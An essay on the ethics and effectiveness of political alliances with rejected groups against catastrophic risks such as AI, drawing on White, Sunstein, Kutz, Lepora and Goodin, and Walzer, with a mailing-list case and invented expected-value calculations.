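# Alliances with political groups whose views one rejects, for the sake of reducing catastrophic risk

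## What an alliance with a rejected group is

People who want to prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, a dictatorship or the loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI), often share that aim with groups whose other views they think are wrong or harmful. These possible partners are rejected groups, and the rejection is usually mutual. An alliance with a rejected group is open cooperation on a narrow objective, meaning a single aim or measure that both sides support. Each side keeps its own identity and stays free to leave.

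On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, the democratic socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, the nationalist strategist who served in Donald Trump's first White House, spoke one after the other at a conference on AI in Washington. Nearly 300 people filled the ballroom (WYSO, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, organised the conference. Both men warned of potentially catastrophic risks and attacked the power of the AI companies (Shepard and Birnbaum, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, 2026). After the 2016 election, Sanders had called Bannon a "racist individual" and demanded that Trump withdraw Bannon's appointment to the White House (The Forward, *Sanders Demands Trump Withdraw Bannon Appointment*). Bannon told the conference audience that nobody could find "any two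 harder partisans" (The Straits Times, *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*).

Whether it was right to form such an alliance and whether it works are separate questions, because an acceptable alliance can fail and a wrong one can succeed. The questions are still partly connected, since most people who defend such an alliance point to the good it will do. On whether it works, Curi (2026) wrote in *Scoop* the day before the event that it was "far from settled" whether the new alliances over AI would turn into policy.

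### The definition

The political theorist Jonathan White knew of no earlier formal account of alliances between political parties when he wrote *The Ethics of Political Alliance* (2018). *The Ethics of Political Alliance* describes an alliance as an association of associations, because it joins groups that already exist. Its members belong first to their own party, union or church, and they have to keep reconciling what the alliance does with what their own group stands for. Each group joins by choice and can leave, so the groups must stay separable. Each keeps its own rules and way of making decisions, and any committee that runs the joint work exists alongside them.

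The partners also cooperate openly. They usually announce the pact, because publicity can change how people see them or discourage an opponent. But they then cannot deny the alliance if it proves unpopular.

These features separate an alliance from three things that people confuse with it. In a merger, the groups dissolve into one body, so their members have no separate groups to return to. Friends have a direct tie with no end date, whereas allies deal with each other temporarily and through their groups. Parties to a secret deal hide the cooperation that allies announce, and White does not count even a secret treaty between states as an alliance. These distinctions matter a good deal when the partner is a rejected group. A merger would bring the group's other views into one's own programme, and friendship would suggest some regard for them. Secrecy would spare both sides embarrassment,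 but it would stop their members from judging what their leaders had agreed.

White wrote about political parties, which he distinguishes from states and firms. Observers usually take allied states or firms to be reconciling interests, but parties have principles at stake, and agreeing on principles differs from bargaining over interests. Movements against war or uncontrolled AI resemble parties in this respect.

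By this definition the Washington event is a borderline case. It was public and bound nobody, but Sanders and Bannon are individuals rather than groups, and they were connected by an invitation from the same organiser. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, had spoken in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) in April of a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", a joke he said he shared with his wife. A coalition is an alliance of many groups, and the word suits the whole day better than its two best-known speakers, because the programme Curi described also included the president of a teachers' union, the archbishop of San Francisco and a leader of the National Association of Evangelicals.

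### The forms, from loosest to closest

White places party pacts on a spectrum from non-aggression to a shared programme for government. Alliances between movements can be one step looser than non-aggression, and they take more intermediate forms.

- Parallel action: groups work for the same measure without joint statements, events or organisation. A conservative writer came close to this in The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a column that endorses Sanders's fears about AI after years of opposing his health-care and climate plans. The writer expected to part from him over remedies, so the two shared an alarm more than a measure.
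- Non-aggression: the partners agree to leave each other alone. White's example is a pair of parties that choose not to campaign against each other on certain issues.
- A joint letter or declaration: the partners put their names to one text and answer for what it contains. The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for protecting human agency and avoiding concentrations of power, is a text of this type.
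- Shared events: the partners appear on one programme, as Sanders and Bannon did.
- Shared money and staff: the partners run an organisation together. The Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, which argues for restraint in American foreign policy, had a conservative head, Andrew Bacevich, and many progressives among its people when the historian Samuel Moyn, one of them, described it in Dissent's *The Ethics of Coalition-Building*.
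- An electoral pact: parties coordinate before a vote. British politicians of the left and centre-left proposed a "progressive alliance" against the Conservatives in 2016, with proportional representation among its goals. They tended to leave out the UK Independence Party, White notes, although it too might have gained from that reform.
- Shared government: parties divide the ministries and answer for the results together. Norway's Labour, Socialist Left and Centre parties were allied in this way from 2005 to 2013.

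Parallel action falls outside White's definition because the groups don't coordinate. It still belongs on the list, since a group can usually do it instead of allying.

Partners further along the range have more to disentangle if they part. The public also has more reason to take their cooperation for approval, though here the order is less reliable, since a shared payroll may attract no attention while one photograph attracts a great deal. News reports may also lose a distinction that the partners drew carefully. Sanders's staff evidently thought his exact distance from Bannon mattered. *From Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, US political figures sound alarms* (Wagner and Vigdor) reports that his spokesperson said beforehand that the two men would not share a stage. They did not appear on stage together, but *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) said they had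 "shared a stage", and WYSO placed them on "the same stage".

### What a catastrophic aim changes

Mixed alliances are common in ordinary politics. Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley argued together for more pandemic relief in the weeks before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, as Moyn recalls in Dissent. A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill or subjugate people on a very large scale. An alliance to reduce such a risk is easier to justify than a joint campaign for relief payments in some ways and harder in others.

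The most obvious reason for such an alliance is the size of the stakes. Suppose an event would kill a billion people and some measure lowers its probability by one percentage point. In expectation, the measure saves 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million lives, and most complaints about a partner look minor by comparison. But the same calculation would excuse almost any partner and almost any concession, which is a reason to be wary of it. It also leaves out the chance that the partner, strengthened by the alliance, will do great harm of its own.

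The harm would fall on everyone, including members of the rejected group. They can therefore sincerely want to prevent it, and nobody has to offer them favours on other issues in return. Sanders appealed to this shared interest in Washington when he said, according to Curi, that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue and was "as American as apple pie". But because the danger is shared, each group can also hope that others will do the work while it protects its own reputation.

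People who expect a disaster within a few years may also lack the time to build agreement slowly, case by case, and see which compromises make sense, as Moyn advises the American left and right to do in Dissent. They may be unable to wait for a partner's other opinions to soften, or for a majority they would like better. White allows that an immediate threat may justify relaxing the norms that suit calmer conditions. But leaders who want fewer constraints have reason to declare an emergency, and their members may have no good way to check whether it is real.

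People also disagree about how likely the danger is. WYSO reports that Trump wrote the day before the conference that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", and that Bannon, who had come to warn about the technology, still told the audience "We're not doomers". Someone who puts the probability near zero will see only drawbacks in an alliance with Bannon or Sanders, while a colleague with the same moral principles who puts it at one in ten may see a duty. Many quarrels that seem to be about the partner's character are probably about how likely the danger is, and no one can settle that question by waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens. Agreeing on the probability would not be enough either, because the partners may want opposite remedies. Sanders asked for a treaty with China, and Bannon asked for China to be cut off from American technology.

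### Four objections and a reply

White separates an alliance's effects on outsiders from its effects on the groups inside it. When critics object to alliances with rejected groups, their charges of complicity and legitimation are mainly about harm to outsiders, while their charges of dilution and capture are mainly about harm to the partners and their own members.

Complicity means sharing in the blame for a wrong that someone else commits. An ally's votes, money or reputation may help the rejected group do the things one rejects it for. In Dissent, Moyn gives the example of progressives who want to curb the power of the Supreme Court and could work with conservatives who have long denounced that power. Some of those conservatives want to extinguish abortion rights, and a weaker court might make that easier. The progressives could contribute to that result without intending it. Moyn also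 thinks that some bargains are noxious however large the benefit, such as an agreement to enslave someone for an enormous collective gain. If he is right, then in some cases an ally cannot answer the charge of complicity by calculating the expected number of lives saved.

Legitimation means making a group or its views more acceptable to the public by appearing with it. When Cenk Uygur, co-creator of the progressive news programme The Young Turks, joined the conservative activist Charlie Kirk on stage at a Turning Point USA conference in 2024, viewers accused him and his co-host of befriending "actual fascists". He answered that he had changed none of his opinions, and asked: "Are we never going to talk to each other?" The Daily Dot's *Left-wing critics fume over the Young Turks' Cenk Uygur* reports this exchange and a complaint from the other side, in which an account named Gays for Trump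 told people who had applauded Uygur that they were an embarrassment. Angry posts are good evidence that supporters on both sides resent such appearances, but they don't show whether an appearance makes anyone's views more respectable to the public.

Dilution is the loss of one's own aims while keeping a partner, and it can happen unintentionally. Groups shelve a demand to preserve unity, and after some years their supporters can no longer say what they stand for. In Austria, for example, the social democratic SPÖ and the conservative ÖVP governed together for so long that they acquired a single name, "SPÖVP". White mentions a less visible version, in which the issue that brought the partners together dominates their campaigning and pushes aside more important issues. A movement against a catastrophe may also cut its demand down to whatever the partner will sign and end up with a measure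 too weak to prevent it.

Capture occurs when one partner comes to control the alliance, or the other partner, for its own ends. The larger ally is usually the one suspected of it. White cites studies of alliances between social democrats and the radical left in which the social democrats, typically the bigger party, often pulled their partners away from their core demands. He adds that negotiation may require secrecy, which strengthens leaders against their own members, so a few leaders may gain even where neither group dominates the other. Newcomers to a large party can also be accused of capturing it. Common Dreams (2020) quoted the charge that conservatives who joined the Democrats against Trump had achieved, above all, "a centrist containment of the left". A centrist Democrat might reply that the conservatives had simply won some arguments, and it is often hard for outsiders to tell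 whether a group has fallen under someone's control or has changed its mind.

Defenders of alliances answer all four objections by saying that refusal has victims too. Moyn writes in Dissent that those who insist on principled stances that cannot be realised recommend "a purity only the privileged can afford". He was writing about American elections, where fewer than 80,000 votes swung the presidency in 2016 and fewer than 45,000, in three states, in 2020. With margins like these, a movement that turns away partners may lose, and the people who then go without health care or protection from the police are seldom the ones who made that choice. A catastrophe would also harm people who had no part in the decision, including children and foreigners. Refusing one partner can also mean working with others. As White points out, the Belgian parties that shut out the far-right Vlaams Blok in the 1980s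 had to be willing to work with one another instead, which required different compromises.

Moyn does not think the reply defeats every objection, since he also warns that a rotten bargain can produce a majority not worth having. The reply also holds only if the alliance would have changed the outcome. If the measure would have passed without the rejected group, or failed even with its help, refusing the alliance left nobody worse off.

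## Moral tests for a permissible alliance

Even when refusing a partner might let a disaster happen, people need some way to tell which alliances they may make and on what terms. White's *The Ethics of Political Alliance* approaches this from the participants' point of view. White mostly sets outsiders aside because he thinks their claims matter much less if the participants cannot justify the alliance to themselves. His tests therefore address dilution and capture, and other writers' work is needed to assess complicity and legitimation.

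### Why ally at all

White collects the reasons that British politicians and activists gave for a progressive alliance and restates them in general form. He rejects two arguments that alliance is good in itself and accepts two that treat it as a means.

One of the rejected arguments is that no party has a monopoly on wisdom, so parties decide better together. Its defenders might mean that partners will argue until they converge on better views, but partners who had converged could merge. Or they might mean that each partner keeps its programme but holds it less dogmatically. White replies that parties can learn as much from opponents, and that only some partners have anything to teach. His main objection is that the argument belittles commitment. Party members can admit that they may be mistaken, but if they thought their party's aims were so defective that they always had to be combined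 with another party's, they would have little reason to belong to it.

The other rejected argument is that an alliance gives more citizens a voice, because each party has old ties to its own voters that a merged party could not easily recreate. White answers that, besides speaking for a fixed group, parties try to show everyone that their programme serves the public. Two programmes that each claim to be good for the whole country will often contradict each other when combined. He also points out that the argument, taken to its conclusion, would justify an alliance of every party.

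Few people would ally with a rejected group for either reason. A disarmament campaigner could learn a lot from nationalists about why their voters distrust treaties, but a conversation would be enough for that.

White accepts that parties may ally to pursue a shared aim. Two parties that both want publicly owned transport, for example, can coordinate their statements, votes or campaigns to get it, without seeking agreement on anything else. The aim has to be part of what the party stands for, so winning office is not a sufficient reason by itself.

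White also accepts an argument from imperfect institutions, which applies when parties face an adversary that the political system keeps dominant. The clearest case is a rising authoritarian party. Because it threatens every democratic party's ability to pursue any aim, White thinks democrats may have a civic duty to ally against it. A harder case is a party that respects democracy but holds power because of a disproportionate electoral system. Its opponents might agree not to compete for the same seats, or campaign together for electoral reform, even if their programmes are far apart. White cautions that changing the rules at one party's expense can itself be undemocratic, that the excluded party can win votes by denouncing its opponents as a cartel, and that voters may vote tactically without any pact.

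Movements trying to prevent a catastrophe can use this second argument only when institutions protect their adversary, as when an industry can outspend all its critics or a government can ignore them. The gravity of the danger does not by itself show that anything is wrong with the institutions. A movement that has merely failed to persuade people has to rely on shared aims, so it matters a great deal what counts as sharing an aim.

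### Agreement without shared reasons

White thinks the partners need to share more than a policy. One party may want publicly owned transport to reduce air pollution while another wants it as an economic stimulus. He calls agreement on a policy for different reasons a modus vivendi. Germany's Social Democrats and Christian Democrats had one in the early 2000s, when they agreed on the Hartz IV welfare reforms but justified them differently. Each side has to set aside its broader principles to make sense of such a pact, and White considers it a "problematic foundation for an alliance" even when neither side gives anything up. If both parties instead believe that utilities are an essential public good, their members can see the alliance as an extension of what they already stand for.

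The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends the kind of agreement that White distrusts. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes settle on an outcome and a modest explanation of it without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein thinks this promotes social stability and lets people who disagree deeply show each other respect. His Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extend the point from courts to democratic discussion. They open with a passage in which John Stuart Mill observes that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends.

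The two writers disagree partly because they have different settings in mind. A court decides a case and moves on, whereas allies have to keep making decisions as circumstances change. Suppose a pacifist church and a taxpayers' league both want the government to cancel a new missile, the church because it could kill millions of people and the league because it is expensive. If the manufacturer halves the price, the league no longer has a reason to work with the church. An agreement without shared reasons is therefore safer for a single vote than for a ten-year campaign. The church and the league could ask each other at the start what would change their minds, to learn what is likely to end the alliance.

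White's condition may be easier to meet when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. People who want to avoid a nuclear war usually share a reason, that the deaths would be terrible, even though they lack a shared political programme. The alliance between the church and the league is a modus vivendi, but one between a church and a nationalist party that both fear for their families' lives is closer to the principled agreement White asks for.

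Partners can also leave their differences unresolved by agreeing on something vague. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreement on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, from agreement on particular practices. A declaration in favour of human agency is an agreement of the first kind, while a promise to support one clause of one bill is of the second. Signatories to the declaration may draw opposite conclusions from it about trade with China. An abstract text will probably attract more signatures, but a particular promise looks safer with a group whose views one rejects, since a partner who has signed a vague text can claim that it supports policies one objects to.

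Bernice Johnson Reagon, a civil rights activist and the founder of the singing group Sweet Honey in the Rock, argued in a 1981 speech at the West Coast Women's Music Festival that people should not judge coalition work by how comfortable it feels. *Bernice Johnson Reagon's Musical Coalition Politics, 1966–81* (Stacks, 2024) reports that she challenged an audience of mainly white feminists to take up coalition politics, in which groups first embrace and nurture their own identities and only then work together. She told them that the time when people could have a space that was "yours only" was ending. Washington Monthly's *It's Time to Leave Home* (2015) quotes this passage, which continues, "There is no hiding place." In her view, people gather strength at home, among those like themselves, and do coalition work elsewhere, with people who are not at home with each other.

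Reagon and White both want allied groups to stay distinct. But White expects partners to explain their alliance through some family resemblance, such as belonging to the left, and Reagon would have found that a narrow basis for choosing allies. Her speech still gives only limited support to alliances with groups whose views one rejects. She was asking feminists to work with other people in movements for liberation, which is very different from asking a group to work with a party that wants to deport some of the group's members. Those members would also bear far more of the discomfort than the leaders who negotiate the pact.

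### What allies owe each other and their members

A pact creates obligations even if its only justification is its usefulness. The partners rely on each other in public and make sacrifices on the understanding that the others will do their part. White thinks these obligations are weaker than those within a party, because everyone knows that an ally may leave. He proposes several norms that he wants allies to keep in mind even in an emergency.

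The members of each party should review the alliance continually, not just vote on it at the start, because the alliance changes its surroundings and may turn into something they never approved. Regular review also limits the leaders' power.

White's norm of coherence requires that each party can explain the alliance in terms of its own commitments. This includes criticising the partner openly where they disagree, to show publicly that the cooperation is conditional. The norm also rules out partners with too little in common. White applies this even to alliances of last resort, which is hard to reconcile with his view that "remote" parties may combine against a dominant adversary. He says only that they should work within coherence "in the first instance".

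Protected commitments are the aims a party cannot give up without losing its purpose. During the alliance, it must make progress on them and may not go backwards. White distinguishes additive compromise, in which the agreement includes parts of both positions, from subtractive compromise, in which a side drops what the other cannot accept. Allies may drop many things, but not their protected commitments, which he recommends writing down. Norway's governing alliance of 2005 to 2013 began with such a document, the Soria Moria declaration, and moved to the right in its later years. White thinks the declaration slowed that shift. It later helped members of the Socialist Left Party show where the alliance had gone wrong and claim credit for its popular policies.

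Adding priorities can also do damage, because new ones may crowd out old ones. White suggests that parties freeze their constitutions during an alliance, so that when they leave they can undo whatever they took on for its sake. A party may still decide later that it likes an ally's idea for its own reasons.

All of this concerns parties, which have policies on most subjects and members who can vote on them. A single-issue campaign often has neither, and its leaders may answer to a board and a few donors while its subscribers have never voted on anything. Such a campaign needs a substitute for review by members, perhaps a published agreement with an end date and a survey of supporters before renewal.

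The rule on protected commitments carries over easily. A campaign for a binding treaty gives up its sole purpose if it accepts a voluntary code to keep a partner. The rule against constitutional change also carries over, because a disarmament charity that added border control to its statement of aims would be spending its donors' money on a cause they didn't give it for.

The coherence test is harder to apply to a single-issue campaign. Its supporters already back it for different reasons, so the campaign is itself something like a modus vivendi, and it can hardly require more unity with an ally than it has among its own supporters. Open criticism of the ally is also awkward. A socialist party can attack its ally's immigration policy because it has one of its own, but a disarmament group has none and may lose supporters who disagree if it adopts one. If it says nothing, the public may take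 its silence for approval. It could announce that it takes no position beyond its narrow objective and that its supporters are free to oppose the ally on everything else. This is reasonable when the disagreement is about tax rates, but it will sound evasive to supporters whom the ally is attacking.

### Two accounts of complicity

Someone can obey all of White's norms and still help a partner harm outsiders. Philosophers disagree about when such help makes a person complicit, and the answer affects how an ally should limit its role in the alliance.

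The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are complicit in what a group does when they intend to do their part in it, and that each is accountable for the group's act "independently of the actual difference I make". Peter Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* illustrates this with the Allied bombing of Dresden. Even if the same number of civilians would have died without him, an airman on the raid has a moral connection to their deaths that a man at home in Iowa lacks. That connection calls for regret, memory and self-scrutiny, and perhaps for active support of peace with Germany afterwards.

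On this principle, it matters how the partners describe their joint project. A group that works with a party to pass one treaty intends to take part in passing that treaty. If it joins an electoral pact to bring the party to power, it will find it much harder to disclaim responsibility for the party's other policies. This is a good moral reason to keep the objective narrow. Some critics find Kutz's condition too lenient. Lawson (2013) argues that people are blameworthy for collective harms in which they knowingly participate, whatever they intended.

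Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin also make knowledge central in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), which starts from aid work in war zones. Hugo Slim's review in *Ethics & International Affairs* (2013) recounts the exchange that prompted the book. After a medical talk, a young soldier asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when raping someone. She said yes, and then wondered whether her answer had made her complicit in any rape he went on to commit.

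Lepora and Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong. In the précis of their book (2017), they distinguish it from carrying out a wrong together, which makes everyone involved a principal with full responsibility, and from involvement that has no causal effect. Someone who pardons a wrong wholly in the past, for example, is not complicit, though they may be to blame for something else. A secondary contributor is complicit if the contribution was voluntary and they knew, or should have known, both that they were contributing and that what they contributed to was wrong. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, stress that the contributor need not share the wrongdoer's aims. Catholic moral theologians draw similar distinctions in their much older doctrine of cooperation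 with wrongdoing.

Kutz's test can therefore be stricter or more lenient than Lepora and Goodin's, depending on the case. On Kutz's view, a group that signs a joint statement with a cruel clause in it is accountable even if its signature had no effect. Lepora and Goodin would call the group complicit only if its signature at least might have helped. But they would plainly count someone who knowingly supplies a wrongdoer without joining the plan as complicit, while it is much less clear that Kutz would.

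Lepora and Goodin also set out how much blame an act of complicity carries. A reader's notes on their sixth chapter, *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, reproduce the formula, which runs, with small changes of wording:

pro tanto blameworthiness = function of (badness of the principal wrongdoing, responsibility for the contributory act, extent of the contribution, extent of the purpose shared with the principal wrongdoer)

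"Pro tanto" means so far as this consideration goes, before one weighs anything on the other side. In symbols, as Joseph Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* presents it, the formula is

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

where CB is complicit blameworthiness and the other letters stand for the factors of responsibility (RF), badness (BF), contribution (CF) and shared purpose (SP). Responsibility appears in both terms, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery and carries no blame. If the shared purpose is zero, blame can still be positive, because of the first term.

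### The shared mailing list

Imagine a disarmament group that allies with a party to oppose a new class of nuclear missile. The group shares its mailing list with the party so that both can invite people to a rally. A month later, the party uses the list for a campaign against immigrants. The group's leaders are appalled, but the party's leaders think they are warning voters about a real problem.

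The badness factor measures the campaign itself. Lepora and Goodin separate the badness of a wrong from the blameworthiness of whoever commits it, so the sincerity of the party's staff does not affect this factor. The content of the letters matters a great deal. Many people will see nothing wrong with letters arguing for lower immigration quotas, but almost everyone will see a wrong in letters that falsely accuse a local family of a crime. The formula cannot settle how bad the campaign is, because someone has to judge that before putting in a value, and the allies judge it differently.

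Responsibility depends on whether the group acted voluntarily and on what it knew or should have known. Nobody forced it to hand over the list. If the party had campaigned against immigrants for years, the group should have foreseen the danger, even if nobody there thought about it. If the party had never mentioned immigrants and had promised in writing to use the list only once, the group may not be responsible at all.

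Lepora and Goodin judge the extent of a contribution by how essential the help was, how directly it led to the wrong, whether the helper could reverse it, and who made the plan. The party could have bought another list, so the group's help was not essential, and the group had no part in planning the campaign. But the letters followed directly from the group's help, and the group cannot take back addresses that the party has copied.

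With invented values between 0 and 1, the arithmetic might run as follows. Let badness be 0.6, responsibility 0.8, contribution 0.2 and shared purpose 0. Then

CB = (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2) + (0.8 × 0) = 0.096

If the group sends an updated list after seeing the letters, its responsibility rises to 1 and the total to 0.12. If the officer who sends it also quietly approves of the campaign, with a shared purpose of 0.5, that officer's total is 0.12 + 0.5 = 0.62. The numbers have no meaning in themselves, but the last total shows a weakness in the symbolic version. The formula does not multiply shared purpose by badness, so sympathy with a petty wrong adds as much as sympathy with an atrocity unless one builds the difference into SP. The second term also stays positive when the contribution is zero, although there is no complicity without a contribution. One therefore has to check that the act counts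 as complicity before using the formula.

Kutz's principle gives a different result. The group and the party intended to oppose a missile together, and the letters about immigrants were not part of that plan, so on his principle alone the group did not take part in the letter campaign. If the group had shared the list to help the party win seats, it would have taken part, because the letters would then belong to a project it had joined.

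The group may also have wronged its subscribers directly, apart from any complicity in what the other organisation did. Subscribers gave their addresses to hear about disarmament, and the group passed those addresses to an organisation that some of them may fear. It could have avoided both problems by keeping the list and sending the invitation itself.

The party faces the same risks. Suppose the group had received the party's list and used it to recruit volunteers to house asylum seekers. Party members who believe that immigration harms their towns would feel that their leaders had helped an opponent, and they could apply the same formula with their own values.

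A positive result does not mean that the group should never have made the alliance. Slim reports that Lepora and Goodin want people to notice early that they have "a case to answer". Stanbury and colleagues, writing about doctors whose fertility clinics push unproven treatments, argue that a complicit person's overall blame depends partly on how they respond. Doctors can challenge the practice, reduce their own part in it, or at least declare and justify that part while raising concerns, but a token gesture is not enough. The disarmament group might demand that the party stop, tell its subscribers what happened, and leave the alliance if the party refuses. If it stays silent to save the rally, it is more to blame.

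The same scheme applies to appearances on a shared stage. Lepora and Goodin call close association with a wrongdoer "consorting", and Reagle explains that consorting becomes complicity only when it contributes to the harm. Critics who accuse a politician of complicity for speaking at the same conference as an extremist are therefore right only if the appearance legitimizes the extremist. If it makes nobody more willing to support the extremist, it may be in bad taste, but it isn't complicity in what the extremist does.

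### Dirty hands

Suppose the group judges its case correctly, in that the danger was real, the alliance stops the missile, and no other partner would have sufficed. The immigrants who received hateful letters, or whose neighbours did, have still suffered. It is disputed whether the group has wronged them.

Michael Walzer's essay "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973) is the standard defence of the view that a political leader can do what is right, all things considered, and still be guilty of a wrong. One of his examples involves a kind of alliance, in which a decent candidate can win an election only by promising school building contracts to a dishonest ward boss. Walzer wants the candidate to make the deal if enough depends on the election, but also to feel guilty about it, since the guilt shows that he took the moral rule he broke seriously.

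The phrase "dirty hands" comes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which the communist leader Hoederer wants his party to share power with its political enemies. Charles Blattberg's *Dirty Hands* quotes Hoederer's speech to a young comrade who insists on purity. Hoederer says his own hands are dirty "right up to the elbows" and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Walzer shares Hoederer's doubts about purity but is uneasy about leaders who don't suffer for what they do. He complained of Machiavelli's ideal prince that "we want a record of his anguish" and do not get one.

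Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, hold that an alliance was right if it had the best outcome available, even if it also did harm, so the leader who made it has no reason to feel guilty. Blattberg quotes the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who saw talk of dirty hands as "conceptual confusion". On this view, the leader may regret that there was no better option, but remorse would be a mistake because it is for people who have done wrong.

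I find the dispute easiest to judge from the victims' position.

An immigrant family whose neighbours turned on them because of the letters could reasonably expect an apology and some help, even if they were glad the missile was gone. Walzer can explain this directly, because he thinks the group owes them something. Consequentialists can also recommend the apology, since it repairs trust and makes leaders more careful next time. But if an apology would do no good, for instance because the family will never learn where the party got the addresses, Walzer would still hold that the group owes them something, while consequentialists would not.

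Lepora and Goodin are closer to Walzer here. They hold that contributing to a wrong may be the best thing to do in a bad situation and still be wrong in itself. Reagle reports that they think it more honest to call the lesser evil an evil than to deny that it is one because one's intentions were pure. Slim expects some readers who consider certain regimes or industries wholly unacceptable to find this too permissive, because it implies that helping them is sometimes best. Walzer's view also doesn't forbid any partner outright, whereas Avishai Margalit holds that one must refuse a "rotten compromise" whatever the consequences.

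When the stakes are catastrophic, Walzer and his consequentialist critics will often recommend the same alliance, so a group has to guard against talking itself into one. In a Prospect column written during Russia's war in Ukraine, Julian Baggini accepts that keeping one's hands clean can be "moral self-indulgence". But he adopts the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards's rule that anyone who supports a policy that does clear harm must justify it, and he thinks those who want to go on dealing with dictators usually cannot. Blattberg wants people to try to reconcile the conflicting values before they settle for a dirty compromise. For the disarmament group, that would mean looking for another partner, or working in parallel with the party without sharing anything, before signing a pact.

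### Harm to oneself and effects on others

Some members of religious communities, which have long faced these choices, worry that an alliance can harm the character of those who join it, a concern the philosophers above say little about. In *The Anatomy of Unholy Alliances* (Jewish Action, 2020), Mark Bane, then president of the Orthodox Union, an American Jewish organisation, separates the effects of an objectionable partner on the alliance, on oneself and on others.

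The alliance may suffer because the partner is unreliable or because better partners stay away. Bane adds a religious concern, that God may not help an alliance with an unworthy partner. The harm to oneself is partly practical, since a bad reputation puts off future allies, and partly spiritual. Bane quotes the Psalmist, who does not "consort with scoundrels", and believes that allying with evil always dulls one's moral sense to some degree, even when the alliance is justified. Even if a group passed every test of complicity, its staff might stop noticing remarks that would have shocked them a year earlier.

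An alliance affects others by legitimizing the partner. Bane weighs all these costs against the urgency of the need, and he thinks a great enough need could justify working with almost any partner. He also thinks that even people with a noble cause must count the costs. His opening example is Nelson Mandela, whom some American Jews refused to support around 1990 because of his ties to Yasser Arafat, Muammar Gaddafi and Fidel Castro. Mandela was just as selective by a different standard, saying that his movement's attitude to any country depended on that country's attitude to its struggle.

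Bane suggests that a person and a movement may need to be treated differently. Rabbi Yosef Chaim Sonnenfeld, a leader of Jerusalem's strictly Orthodox Jews in the early twentieth century, refused to associate with secular Zionists. Yet he appointed Jacob Israël de Haan, a writer whose private life broke religious law, as his community's spokesman. Bane guesses that Sonnenfeld thought a movement was defined by its goals but a man was not defined by his private weaknesses. The distinction is less useful for politicians like Bannon or Sanders, because their opponents object to their public goals.

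Orthodox Jews have argued most about legitimation. After the Second World War they disagreed over whether Orthodox organisations should belong to the Synagogue Council of America, which included other branches of Judaism. Hardliners said that even limited association implied that the principles of the faith were open to debate. The accommodating side said its contacts stopped short of recognition and that refusing contact drove other Jews further from Orthodoxy. Bane points out that both sides thought it wrong to validate non-Orthodox doctrine. They disagreed about which kinds of contact validate it, which depends at least partly on what onlookers conclude when they see two groups on the same council.

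## Whether ideologically mixed alliances work: a model and the evidence

Whether an alliance gets its measure adopted is a question of fact, and so is what onlookers conclude from seeing the two groups together. A small calculation shows which facts matter most to a group deciding whether to ally.

### An invented example

Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and a proposed law would cut that chance by one percentage point, to 9%. The law's supporters have a 20% chance of passing it on their own, and a 35% chance if they ally with a group whose other views they reject. All the figures in this example are invented.

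The alliance raises the law's chance of passing by 15 percentage points, so the expected reduction in risk is 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 percentage points, or about one chance in 670 of averting the catastrophe.

Now suppose the partner also wants a law that the first group considers harmful, and that the influence it gains from the alliance raises that law's chance of passing by 2 points. Let C be the badness of the catastrophe and H the badness of the harmful law. The alliance does more good than harm if

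0.15 × 0.01 × C > 0.02 × H

which means that C must be more than about 13 times as large as H. The general form is

Δp × r × C > Δq × H

where Δp is the change in the good law's chance of passing, r is the risk which that law removes, and Δq is the change in the harmful law's chance of passing. The condition counts only consequences, so it leaves out complicity.

The partner can make the same calculation. It counts its own law as a benefit and any help the alliance gives the first group's other causes as a harm. Both groups may conclude that the alliance is worthwhile while disagreeing about which of its side effects are harmful.

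A threshold of thirteen is easy to meet. If the harmful law would cause 1,000 deaths and the catastrophe a billion, the catastrophe is a million times as bad, which is about 75,000 times the threshold. The alliance would still pass the test if it improved the good law's chances by slightly more than two in a million, an amount nobody could predict or detect. When the catastrophe is vast, any partner who helps at all will pass, almost regardless of what that partner wants in return, so the test is useless for choosing between partners.

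But the alliance may make the law less likely to pass. Suppose it drives away churches, donors and legislators who would otherwise have backed the law, much as parts of the left opposed a carbon tax designed to attract conservatives in Washington State. If the law's chance of passing falls from 20% to 15%, the alliance adds 0.05 points of risk and promotes the harmful law as well. It then does net harm whatever the value of C, and the harm grows with C. People who think the stakes are enormous therefore have especially strong reason to find out whom an alliance will repel.

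| Invented scenario | Law's chance of passing | Risk removed if it passes | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 20% | 1 point | 0.20 points |
| Parallel action | 30% | 1 point | 0.30 points |
| Alliance | 35% | 1 point | 0.35 points |
| Alliance that repels supporters | 15% | 1 point | 0.15 points |
| Alliance that halves the law's effect | 35% | 0.5 points | 0.175 points |

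In the last row, the law is much more likely to pass but half as effective, and it reduces the risk by less than the original law did with no allies. In this example, the law has to keep at least four-sevenths of its strength for the alliance to reduce the risk.

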